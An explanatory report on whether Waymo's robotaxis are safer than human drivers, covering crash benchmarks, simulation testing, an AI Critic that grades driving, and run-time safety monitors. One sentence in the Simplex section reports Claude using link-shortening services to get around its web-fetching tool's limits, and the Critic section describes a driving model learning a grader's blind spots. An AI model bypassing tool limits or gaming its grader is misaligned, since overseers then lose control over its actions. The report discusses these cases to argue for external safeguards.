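e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025

The solution is μ ≈ 8.77, the upper end of the range. The lower end is about 0.62, at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 50 gives between 1.2% and 17.5% of the human rate, or a reduction of 82% to 99%. Waymo's cars were very probably much safer than the benchmark, but three crashes are too few to tell whether they had one-sixth or one-eightieth as many serious crashes.

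By June, the expected number had risen to 58, while Waymo's count was still about 3. That count could rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication.

Deaths are harder to assess. At the rate that Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have a 0.2% chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance, a 6% chance of having two or fewer, and a 15% chance of having three or fewer. Waymo had three serious crashes, but its tables combine deaths with serious injuries, so readers can't tell how many were fatal. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

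### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the benchmark group. Nationally in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's cars with the crash rate would make them look much worse than they are.

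The next step is to correct for crashes that aren't reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, turning 100 reported crashes into about 147. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities, but even without the correction, Waymo's cars would have had 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo applies no correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries. If some of those crashes also go unreported, its advantage in those categories is larger than it reports.

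Finally, Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive:

benchmark = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where w is the share of Waymo's miles in each area and r is the human crash rate there. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 1 crash per million miles would then be a 79% reduction instead of 64%.

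The weighting is reasonable because downtown streets are more dangerous per mile, but it also means that a poor estimate for one dense area can greatly change the result.

### Do outsiders get the same result?

Waymo's own researchers developed this method, and the company has an interest in the result. The best-known version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The journal's peer reviewers provided a useful check on the method, but reviewers don't normally recount the crashes. Waymo publishes its mileage by area and the identification number of every crash it counts so that others can repeat the calculation.

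The study sorted crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The same was true in June 2026, when Waymo's cars had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88. A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Insurance claims are another kind of evidence. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study liability claims, which are for damage or injury to others. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared only with people driving recent models, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

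Using insurance claims avoids the problem of crashes missing from police records. Claims also take into account who was responsible, so they are less affected by other drivers hitting a waiting robotaxi. But the Swiss Re research isn't fully independent of Waymo, since three of the six people who wrote the first study also worked on Waymo's own crash research.

Teoh and colleagues' study is the better test of independence. They took the 1,692 reports that companies sent NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving, along with two that had no usable description. For the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

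Only 159 passed that test, and 64 of them involved driverless Waymo cars. Those 64 amount to 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% range 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo reports.

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers counted. Before they decided which to count, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, 83% more than the human figure. Most of the extra crashes were minor contacts that few people would report. The researchers also counted doubtful cases. Of the 64 crashes they included, 39 were only "maybe" serious enough to report, and without those the reduction would have been 88%.

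Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions, some of which were heavily redacted. Their study therefore checks the company's analysis but not its raw data. Systematically hiding injury crashes would be risky, though, because companies must by law report them and the other people involved know they happened.

### The San Francisco discrepancy

The two analyses disagree sharply about San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%, while Teoh and colleagues found its cars only 35% below human drivers on all reportable crashes. Part of the gap comes from comparing different outcomes, since for injury crashes Teoh and colleagues' figures imply a 76% reduction. The human benchmarks also differ:

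| City | Waymo's human benchmark (injury crashes per million miles) | Teoh and colleagues' human rate | Teoh and colleagues' rate after the 32% correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high after the correction, probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives the most weight to the dense streets where its cars usually drive.

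Waymo's approach is better in principle, but San Francisco accounts for more than half of all the injury crashes expected from human drivers. If the corrected figure of 1.87 were right for the city, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 71%. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests inconsistency in which crashes are reportable as another cause of the weak San Francisco result. That could affect the 35% figure, but it matters less for injuries.

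Waymo's injury figures include 7 crashes with pedestrians, against 93 expected, and 9 with cyclists, against 65 expected. A harsher criticism, that Waymo's statistics exclude crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, is therefore wrong about injuries. The advocacy group Center for Auto Safety attributes this criticism to critics in the notes to its podcast episode *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026). Waymo does leave both groups out of a separate chart of how violent its collisions were.

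The evidence on cyclists is less settled than Waymo's 86% reduction suggests. Teoh and colleagues found three reportable crashes with cyclists, a slightly higher rate per mile than human drivers had. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

### The software keeps changing

Bryan Reimer's objection, that old miles came from software Waymo no longer uses, applies to any total that goes back several years. One reply is that the reduction in injury crashes has been stable, at 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after 271.3 million. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes over more than 170 million miles, and the figure has since risen to 95%.

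But each new total includes all the old miles, so a recent decline in safety would be slow to appear. Subtracting the March tables from the June ones gives a better check because it isolates the latest three months. Waymo's cars had about 27 injury crashes in that period, compared with about 161 expected from human drivers. That is an 83% reduction, with a range of roughly 76% to 89%, so there is no sign that newer software was worse on average.

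A single update is harder to judge. Waymo's fleet has about ten injury crashes a month. An update that doubled the rate would produce about twenty, which Waymo would probably notice within about a month. Serious crashes have happened only about once every 90 million miles, or once every 23 weeks at the fleet's recent pace. An update that doubled their rate could be in use for years before the crash record showed the increase. Developers therefore also use simulation to try to estimate how often rare events happen.

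### Empty cars, night driving and freeways

Robotaxis often travel empty, with no occupants to injure in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study, 31 involved empty cars. Only 6 of those caused or might have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with occupied cars. If the rate had been the same for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%.

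Some of the drop in Waymo's injury crashes comes from cars driving with no one inside to be hurt, but most of it does not. Waymo's best argument for this is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Empty driving also adds traffic. Waymo argues that robotaxis would cause a net rise in crashes only if they increased total driving by more than 80%, but the threshold is higher than that. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive about five and a half miles to produce as many injury crashes as one human-driven mile. The comparison is less favourable when a ride replaces a train journey or a walk, because the ride then replaces no human driving.

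Time of day probably biases the comparison with human drivers against Waymo. Crash rates are higher late at night, and robotaxis may do more of their driving then than ordinary cars do. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Without mileage by hour, we can't tell whether Waymo's share is higher because its cars drive more at night or because they cope less well with darkness.

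Leaving out freeways is a more serious gap. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the places Teoh and colleagues studied. Neither comparison covers them, so Waymo can't use its 82% figure to answer the regulators who restricted its cars on freeways in November 2026. The company plans to publish freeway results separately once it has enough miles. The comparisons also leave out driving in snow, because Waymo's data come from cities that get little of it.

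### Average drivers and attentive drivers

The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate comparison with how people actually drive, but stress that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A sober, careful person deciding whether to take a robotaxi might reasonably want a comparison with sober, careful drivers instead.

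Waymo's NIEON model (short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict") describes a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger when it appears. Researchers simulate this driver in a particular situation to calculate whether there would have been a crash, and how severe.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. The collision counts as one injury crash in the statistics, however hard the car braked. The attentive-driver model is meant for such cases. It is used to estimate whether a good driver in the same place would have hit the child, and at what speed.

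Take an invented version in which a child appears 7.5 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 mph, on a dry road where hard braking slows it by 7 metres per second squared:

| Driver | Reaction time | Speed on approach | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 0.25 s | 20 mph | 6 mph |
| Attentive person | 0.7 s | 20 mph | 18 mph |
| Distracted person | 1.5 s | 20 mph | 20 mph |
| Attentive person who had already slowed down | 0.7 s | 12 mph | Stops in time |

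In the first three rows, the automated car does best by a wide margin. The last row is a problem because the comparison measures reactions and braking but not caution if it begins when the child appears and gives every driver the same approach speed. A careful parent driving past double-parked cars outside a school might have been going slower. NHTSA is investigating whether the Santa Monica car was cautious enough, which a fast reaction can't show.

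Nobody has measured the crash rate of attentive drivers, because there is no record of how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64% compared with them. To match Waymo, they would need about 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than average. Some people may be that safe, but most people who think they are must be wrong.

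Reimer wants an even higher bar, telling Sataua that robotaxis have "gotta be magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. One order of magnitude would be a 90% reduction. Waymo's figure for serious crashes is above 90%, although its range extends below that, and its figure for all injuries is under 90%.

### What other operators publish

None of this evidence applies to another company's cars. Judging a company's crash rate requires a count of crashes, the distance driven and a human benchmark for similar streets. US operators have to report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so it is impossible to know the others' crash rates.

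Cruise, which has since closed, had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation in Teoh and colleagues' data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) could estimate its crash rate because California had collected mileage from companies operating there. In San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The comparison covered only about 750,000 Cruise miles and a million Waymo miles, but it is a good reason not to treat "driverless cars" as a single technology with a single safety record.

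Zoox had ten reportable crashes in the same data, none in driverless operation. These crashes therefore don't show how its cars behave without a person on board, and without mileage, they can't be used to calculate a crash rate even for supervised testing.

Tesla's robotaxi service began after the period covered by Teoh and colleagues' data. The Center for Auto Safety points to recent fatal crashes linked to Tesla's driver-assistance systems and to incidents involving its Cybercab robotaxi. These are good reasons to investigate, but a list of crashes can't show whether Tesla's driverless cars are better or worse than human drivers. The company's much larger number of miles with a driver supervising can't show this either.

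For Baidu, the more serious gap is in the crash data. Its total of 390 million automated kilometres (about 240 million miles) is not far short of Waymo's, but someone may have been at the wheel for some of that distance. China also doesn't appear to have a public crash database like NHTSA's. Outsiders would need one, along with a benchmark for Chinese streets, to work out a crash rate for Baidu or its Chinese competitors.

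When mileage is missing, researchers can compare the mix of crashes instead of their frequency, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does for every operator that reports to NHTSA. In Teoh and colleagues' study, for example, 12% of Cruise's driverless crashes happened while a vehicle was backing up, compared with 2% of Waymo's. But a company's share of backing crashes can be high because its cars reverse badly or because they rarely crash in other ways.

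A smaller operator could make a respectable case without driving hundreds of millions of miles. On streets like Waymo's, human drivers would average between seven and eight injury crashes in 2 million miles, with only a 2% chance of two or fewer. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about an 85% chance of two or fewer. If Zoox or Tesla published every injury crash from 2 million driverless miles, outsiders could probably detect an advantage of that size, but they would still know almost nothing about deaths.

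## Can simulation replace road testing?

Simulation could reveal a dangerous software update long before road data would, because a developer can test the update in millions of dangerous situations before installing it in any car. Waymo says its software has driven billions of simulated miles. How much those miles show about safety depends on how closely the simulation matches real streets.

### Replays, scripts and generated worlds

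The simplest simulation replays a recording, or log, of a real drive. This works well for checking perception, such as whether new software detects a cyclist that the old version missed. It becomes misleading once the tested car acts differently from the recorded one, because the other road users don't react to the change. For example, the recorded car may have braked gently for a merging lorry, and the driver behind slowed down too. If the new software brakes harder, the car behind still follows its recorded path and hits the tested car, although a real driver would probably have stopped. A replay can also hide a danger. If the recorded car waited for a pedestrian and the new software edges forward, the recorded pedestrian keeps walking, while a real one might have frozen in front of the car.

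In a scripted scenario, engineers specify the situation and vary its details, so the test covers only situations they thought to include. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, built one test from 11,701 real cases of a vehicle cutting in. They sorted combinations of gap and relative speed by how hard the tested car would have to brake, discarded the trivial ones and those where a crash was unavoidable, and chose 36 of the rest.

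In a generated world, software decides from moment to moment how other road users respond to the tested car and, in the most complete versions, what the car's cameras and lidar would register. If the car swerves, the traffic reacts, and situations can arise that no engineer planned. However, the software has to make simulated people behave like real ones, whereas a recording captures what real people did.

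### Making crashes common without exaggerating the risk

Even a perfect generated world would produce crashes too rarely to be practical. If the chance of a crash in one run is p, then n runs produce about np crashes, and the relative error of the estimate is about

1 / √(np)

For a crash chance of one in a million and an error of 10%, n has to be 100 million, enough to produce about 100 crashes.

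Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous events common in the test and then correcting for having done so. Let x stand for everything that happens around the car in a run, P(x) for its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) for its probability in the test. Let C(x) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Then

p = Σ P(x) C(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × C(x)

The second sum is an average over test runs, with each crash counting only as much as its weight, P(x) / q(x). The estimate from n test runs is the sum of the crashes' weights divided by n.

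Suppose that in ordinary traffic another driver cuts in dangerously close in 1 run out of 10,000, and that the tested car crashes in 1% of those cases. Its crash chance is one in a million. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen in practically every run, the car crashes in about 1% of runs, and each crash has a weight of about 1/10,000. After 10,000 runs, there are about 100 crashes, and the estimate is

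(100 × 1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million

The error is still about 10%, but the test took 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

This works only if the test makes every important kind of crash more common. Suppose the car also has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a cyclist hidden by a lorry, and the test leaves that situation as rare as it is in traffic. The true risk is then two in a million, but 10,000 runs have a 99% chance of containing none of the cyclist crashes. The estimate would look accurate to within 10% while missing half the risk. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) likewise notes that when a neural network has learned the sampler, the estimate is only as good as the sampler's coverage of the rare events.

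### Teaching simulated traffic to be dangerous

Real traffic involves many vehicles making decisions several times a second, so engineers can't easily choose q by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose it. The simulated drivers first learned ordinary behaviour from recordings of real traffic. The network then learned when one of them should do something dangerous, and with what probability, while the others drove normally. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful and contains nothing the network could learn about crashes, so the researchers removed more than 99% of the time steps from its training.

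In 400-metre runs on a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car's chance of crashing rose from about 1 in 6.3 million to 1 in 312. After weighting, the estimate matched the one from ordinary simulated traffic. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. With constant weights, about 9,400 runs would have been enough, so the uneven weights increased the number of runs needed about tenfold. The team also put a real car on two test tracks and had it react to virtual traffic. The estimates from these tracks settled after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million for ordinary traffic.

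Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same result as their ordinary simulated traffic. This does not show that the simulated traffic matches real roads. Their tests also mainly varied the road layout and surrounding vehicles, and left out conditions such as weather.

Some of the same researchers have since built an open simulator and used it to test Autoware, a free self-driving system. *TeraSim* (2025) reported 4.16 Autoware crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate, even though the simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings. Liu and colleagues later found 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The ratio halved mostly because the second comparison used a higher human crash rate.

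Autoware passed only 6 of 14 scripted tests. It avoided pedestrians on a crosswalk in all 50 cases, but hit those crossing elsewhere in 26 of 33. In the generated traffic, it also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault that nobody had scripted a test for and that its developers then fixed. These results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, but they show that the method can find and measure failures without access to the software's inner workings.

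Researchers are also applying importance sampling to language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's parameters to make rare outputs common, then correct for the change. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion. If it works for larger models, it could help estimate how often a robot's language model would choose a dangerous action in a given situation.

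### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates the camera and lidar data its cars would collect in events the fleet has never recorded. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as images. Demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

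Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can make the car drive differently, rearrange the road and the other people on it, or describe a change in words, such as fog or nightfall. By changing how the car drives, they can test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded scene leave holes in the picture when the car strays far from its original route, because no camera captured the view from there. The World Model generates the missing view, which is more useful, but engineers can no longer see where the recorded data ran out. The generated view looks complete even if it leaves out a child who was standing behind a van.

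The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed in the same place. A more efficient version can simulate longer scenes, such as two drivers negotiating a narrow street.

Waymo has published impressive videos of all this but no accuracy figures. It told Axios that the model has "the highest level of realism to date" on internal benchmarks (Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*). It also hasn't reported how many real failures the model helped to prevent.

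One of the videos shows a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. About two months later, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a higher-speed road but drove on, which led to the flood recall in May. NHTSA's recall report doesn't mention simulation, so Waymo may never have simulated a flood on such a road, or may have simulated one without noticing the problem. Either way, simulation can catch such a failure only if engineers choose the right floods to generate and correctly judge what the car does in them.

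### An AI that grades the driving

Waymo uses another AI system, the Critic, for much of that judging. It looks for problems ranging from unsafe or illegal manoeuvres to uncomfortable braking. Waymo says the Critic examines the millions of miles that its cars drive each week, along with tens of billions in simulation. People could not review that much driving themselves, and using the Critic lets them concentrate on the hardest cases.

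Waymo uses the Critic in both training and testing. In simulation, the driving model receives rewards for good driving and penalties for bad. When the Critic flags poor driving on real trips, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains the driving model on it. Waymo then tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked (Waymo).

Waymo says that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But software that learns from a critic can also learn the critic's mistakes. Suppose the Critic doesn't penalise the car for passing close to people on the kerb. If passing closer saves time, training will push the car towards doing it, and the same Critic will then score the result as acceptable. A second critic that wasn't used in training would provide a better test.

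### How do developers measure realism?

An unrealistic simulator can cause false alarms, in which the car fails only because of a flaw in the simulation, or false confidence, in which it passes a test it would fail on the road. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that many simulated crashes leave out the other driver's emergency response, which can cause false alarms by making the collisions unrealistically aggressive. False confidence is more dangerous because engineers investigate failures but have no reason to investigate a pass.

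*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Nearly all reported some kind of check, but only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A simulator can do well in one group and badly in another. For example, its images may look realistic while its cars brake better on wet roads than real cars do.

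Waabi, another self-driving company, measures whether its software drives the same way in simulation as on the road. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, explains the method. Waabi recreates a real drive in its simulator, runs the same version of the software and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi's simulator scored 99.7% on a measure that compares the same drive in simulation and on the road. Urtasun, the company's chief executive, argues convincingly that this is better than comparing overall statistics. A truck might brake hard equally often in both, but for imaginary pedestrians in one and scraps of tyre in the other. Comparing the same drive would expose the difference.

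The 99.7% score is an average, not the probability that a simulated safety result is correct. It can hide a serious mismatch, since 99 perfect matches and one score of 70% also average 99.7%. Even a uniform 0.3% error could matter. If Waabi measures the distance relative to the length of the drive, the error over 600 metres would be 1.8 metres, about half the width of a lane. The published examples are routine highway manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for a vehicle on the shoulder, and Waabi hasn't disclosed how many drives it compared. Urtasun calls the score "irrefutable evidence" of the simulator's faithfulness, but that is much too strong without results for near misses and crashes.

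*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), developed with Waymo's support, applies a similar test to generated video. The researchers gave a driving model a real video and a generated video of the same scene, sampled ten planned paths from each, and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. They found no significant difference in about 70% of 5,000 scenes; a perfect generator would have passed in about 95%. When they stopped telling the generator where the other vehicles were, it put them in the wrong places. A standard score for video quality hardly changed, while the pass rate on the driving test fell to 55%. Since over half the scenes passed even with misplaced vehicles, a pass is weak evidence that a scene is accurate. The generator was an earlier research model with very low resolution, and the Waymo World Model may do much better.

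### When the simulator is wrong

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, separate the errors that more simulation can fix from those it can't. Let r be the true failure rate on the road, s the true rate in the simulator and ŝ the estimate of s from a limited number of runs. Then

ŝ − r = (ŝ − s) + (s − r)

More runs shrink the first bracket but not the second, which is the simulator's own bias. In the earlier example, if real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the true risk is two in a million, but the estimate will settle at one in a million however many runs the developer adds. If spray from wet roads also makes the car twice as likely to crash after a cut-in, the true risk is four in a million. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to reach the estimate, but it doesn't correct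 the bias.

Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road tests, or 3.4%. After they improve the simulator, it produces 1,415 near misses in 50,000 runs, or 2.83%, with a 95% range of about 2.7% to 3.0%. That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The road tests are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5%. Crashes are even harder to compare, because a small sample of real driving will usually contain none, so a simulator that badly underestimates the risk will still match it.

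Developers can adjust a simulator until it reproduces known crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes how Liu and colleagues gave each simulated human driver a chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, then tuned these errors to match real crash data. The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with the real rate of 3.00 in Michigan. This close match mainly shows that the tuning worked. This kind of tuning is a sensible starting point, but human crash statistics can't show how often an automated car's sensors will miss something.

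### Could the driver, simulator and critic share a blind spot?

Waymo's driver, simulator and Critic all draw on the Waymo Foundation Model, so a gap in that model could affect all three. If the model doesn't recognise that a certain arrangement of cones closes a lane, the simulator might rarely generate that arrangement, and when it did, the driver might enter the lane and the Critic might not flag the error.

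If the driver mishandles 1 closure in 1,000 and the Critic independently misses 1% of those mistakes, 1 closure in 100,000 leads to an undetected mistake. If the Critic misses half of them because it misreads the same cones, undetected mistakes occur in 1 closure in 2,000, which is 50 times as often. The Critic could still have an excellent average score, because most of the driving it grades doesn't involve the cones it misreads.

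Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA safety adviser, called it "the ultimate in hubris" to both build and validate world models with simulated data. Philip Koopman asked Axios, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

Waymo's best reply is that much of its evidence comes from outside the simulator. Lidar on its cars measures real distances, riders submit complaints, and other people report crashes to the police. A separate onboard system checks the driver's planned paths against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo also uses several evaluation methods and has people review the results before it releases new software. Because Genie 3 learned from far more than Waymo's own recordings, the World Model may also include situations that the rest of the system handles badly.

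This answers the claim that Waymo has no ground truth, but it doesn't rule out shared blind spots. The Foundation Model supplies some of the signals for the onboard check, so an error in perception could affect both. Waymo also pointed Axios to its low crash rate, which is good evidence about its cars but only indirect evidence about its simulator. The school-bus failures are a warning because cameras on the buses, not Waymo's own tests, showed that its fix had fallen short.

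### What still has to come from the road

Simulation can reveal some faults with little road testing. It can show that a new software version fails a test the old one passed, or that a planner will drive into a closed lane when given particular inputs. Engineers can see that these faults need fixing without knowing how common the situations are.

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A simulator that is effective at generating strange situations could lead engineers to spend their time on faults like these while one that causes failures more often goes unfixed. Liu and colleagues cite research finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand,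 so rare situations such as encounters with tornadoes or elephants probably shouldn't be the priority.

To estimate risk, a developer needs real traffic data on how often dangerous situations happen. Collecting it can take far less driving than counting crashes. In the cut-in example, the developer could observe about a million stretches of road to measure the frequency of dangerous cut-ins to within 10%, then simulate 10,000 cut-ins to find how often the car crashes. Counting crashes on the road instead would take 100 million stretches. The traffic measurements would also remain useful after a software update, while the old crash record would become less relevant. Simulation can replace the extra driving only if the simulated cut-ins are accurate and the developer knows about the other ways the car can crash.

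A developer could test both conditions by publishing a simulated crash forecast before its cars drive the miles. Waymo's fleet has enough injury crashes in three months to show if a forecast of them was off by a factor of two. Checking a forecast of serious crashes would take years.

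## What limits can be enforced while the machine is running?

Simulation and road data help developers estimate how often a machine will fail, and run-time limits can prevent some of those failures. A run-time limit is a check outside the main model that can block or replace the model's action while the machine is operating. Engineers can't prove that a driving model with billions of parameters will always choose a safe path, but they may be able to prove that a small program will reject certain unsafe paths. The program can also keep rejecting them after developers update the driving model.

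### A simple controller behind a clever one

Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" described the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with the task of sorting a list. Engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but they can't prove it for a much faster one. They can still use the fast program if it can only rearrange the list and they check afterwards that the items are in order, which is much easier than sorting them. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

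The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple one that engineers trust, and uses a monitor to switch between them. There may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one, so the monitor checks what state the command would leave the machine in. It rejects any command that might leave the machine in a state the simple controller couldn't handle, and lets the others through.

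*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states that the simple controller can handle "recoverable".

A drone flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall 12 metres away is still in a recoverable state if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, because it needs 10 metres to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second must hand over to the simple controller no later than 11 metres from the wall, because the drone covers a metre between checks.

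Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and works well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

This protection limits the clever controller to actions from which the simple one could recover. If a robotaxi's simple controller can only brake in its lane, the car can never pull out around a stopped van, because braking halfway through would leave it facing oncoming traffic. A backup that can finish the manoeuvre or return to the lane would solve this, but it is harder to prove safe because it needs to perceive and plan. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*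 (2026) makes a similar point about the monitor, whose switching rule has to be safe without giving up too much performance.

The simple parts also have to keep working when the complex part fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety controller and the monitor must run correctly in every control cycle, and that an operating-system fault could crash either of them. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. This behavior is a reason to keep a machine's limits outside the model and to ensure that the model can't bypass them.

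### Waymo's onboard check

Waymo's cars use a related arrangement, in which a learned model generates a path and what Waymo calls a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" checks it. Waymo doesn't appear to have published the check's detailed rules or thresholds, how often it rejects a path, or what the car does after a rejection. So it is unclear whether a simpler controller can take over, as in Simplex, or whether the check only makes the model choose another path.

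The cars that entered closed freeway lanes in November presumably followed paths that had passed the check. The software may not have marked the lanes as closed, or the rules may have allowed the cars to enter them anyway. An outsider can't tell which fault occurred, and each would need a different repair.

### A safe following distance

Other developers have published their rules. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They accept that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car surrounded by traffic can't stop the others from driving into it, so they aim for the car never to cause one. Their rules are mathematical versions of common-sense ones, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking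 care where visibility is limited.

For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- d, the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
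- b_r, the least it will brake afterwards
- b_f, the most the front car might brake

The formula adds up how far the rear car could travel before it stops, then subtracts how far the front car would travel while braking as hard as possible. If both cars are moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 behind and 8 in front, the gap is

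7.5 + 0.375 + 34.03 − 14.06 ≈ 27.8 metres

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has already stopped, it must not start. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will not hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f.

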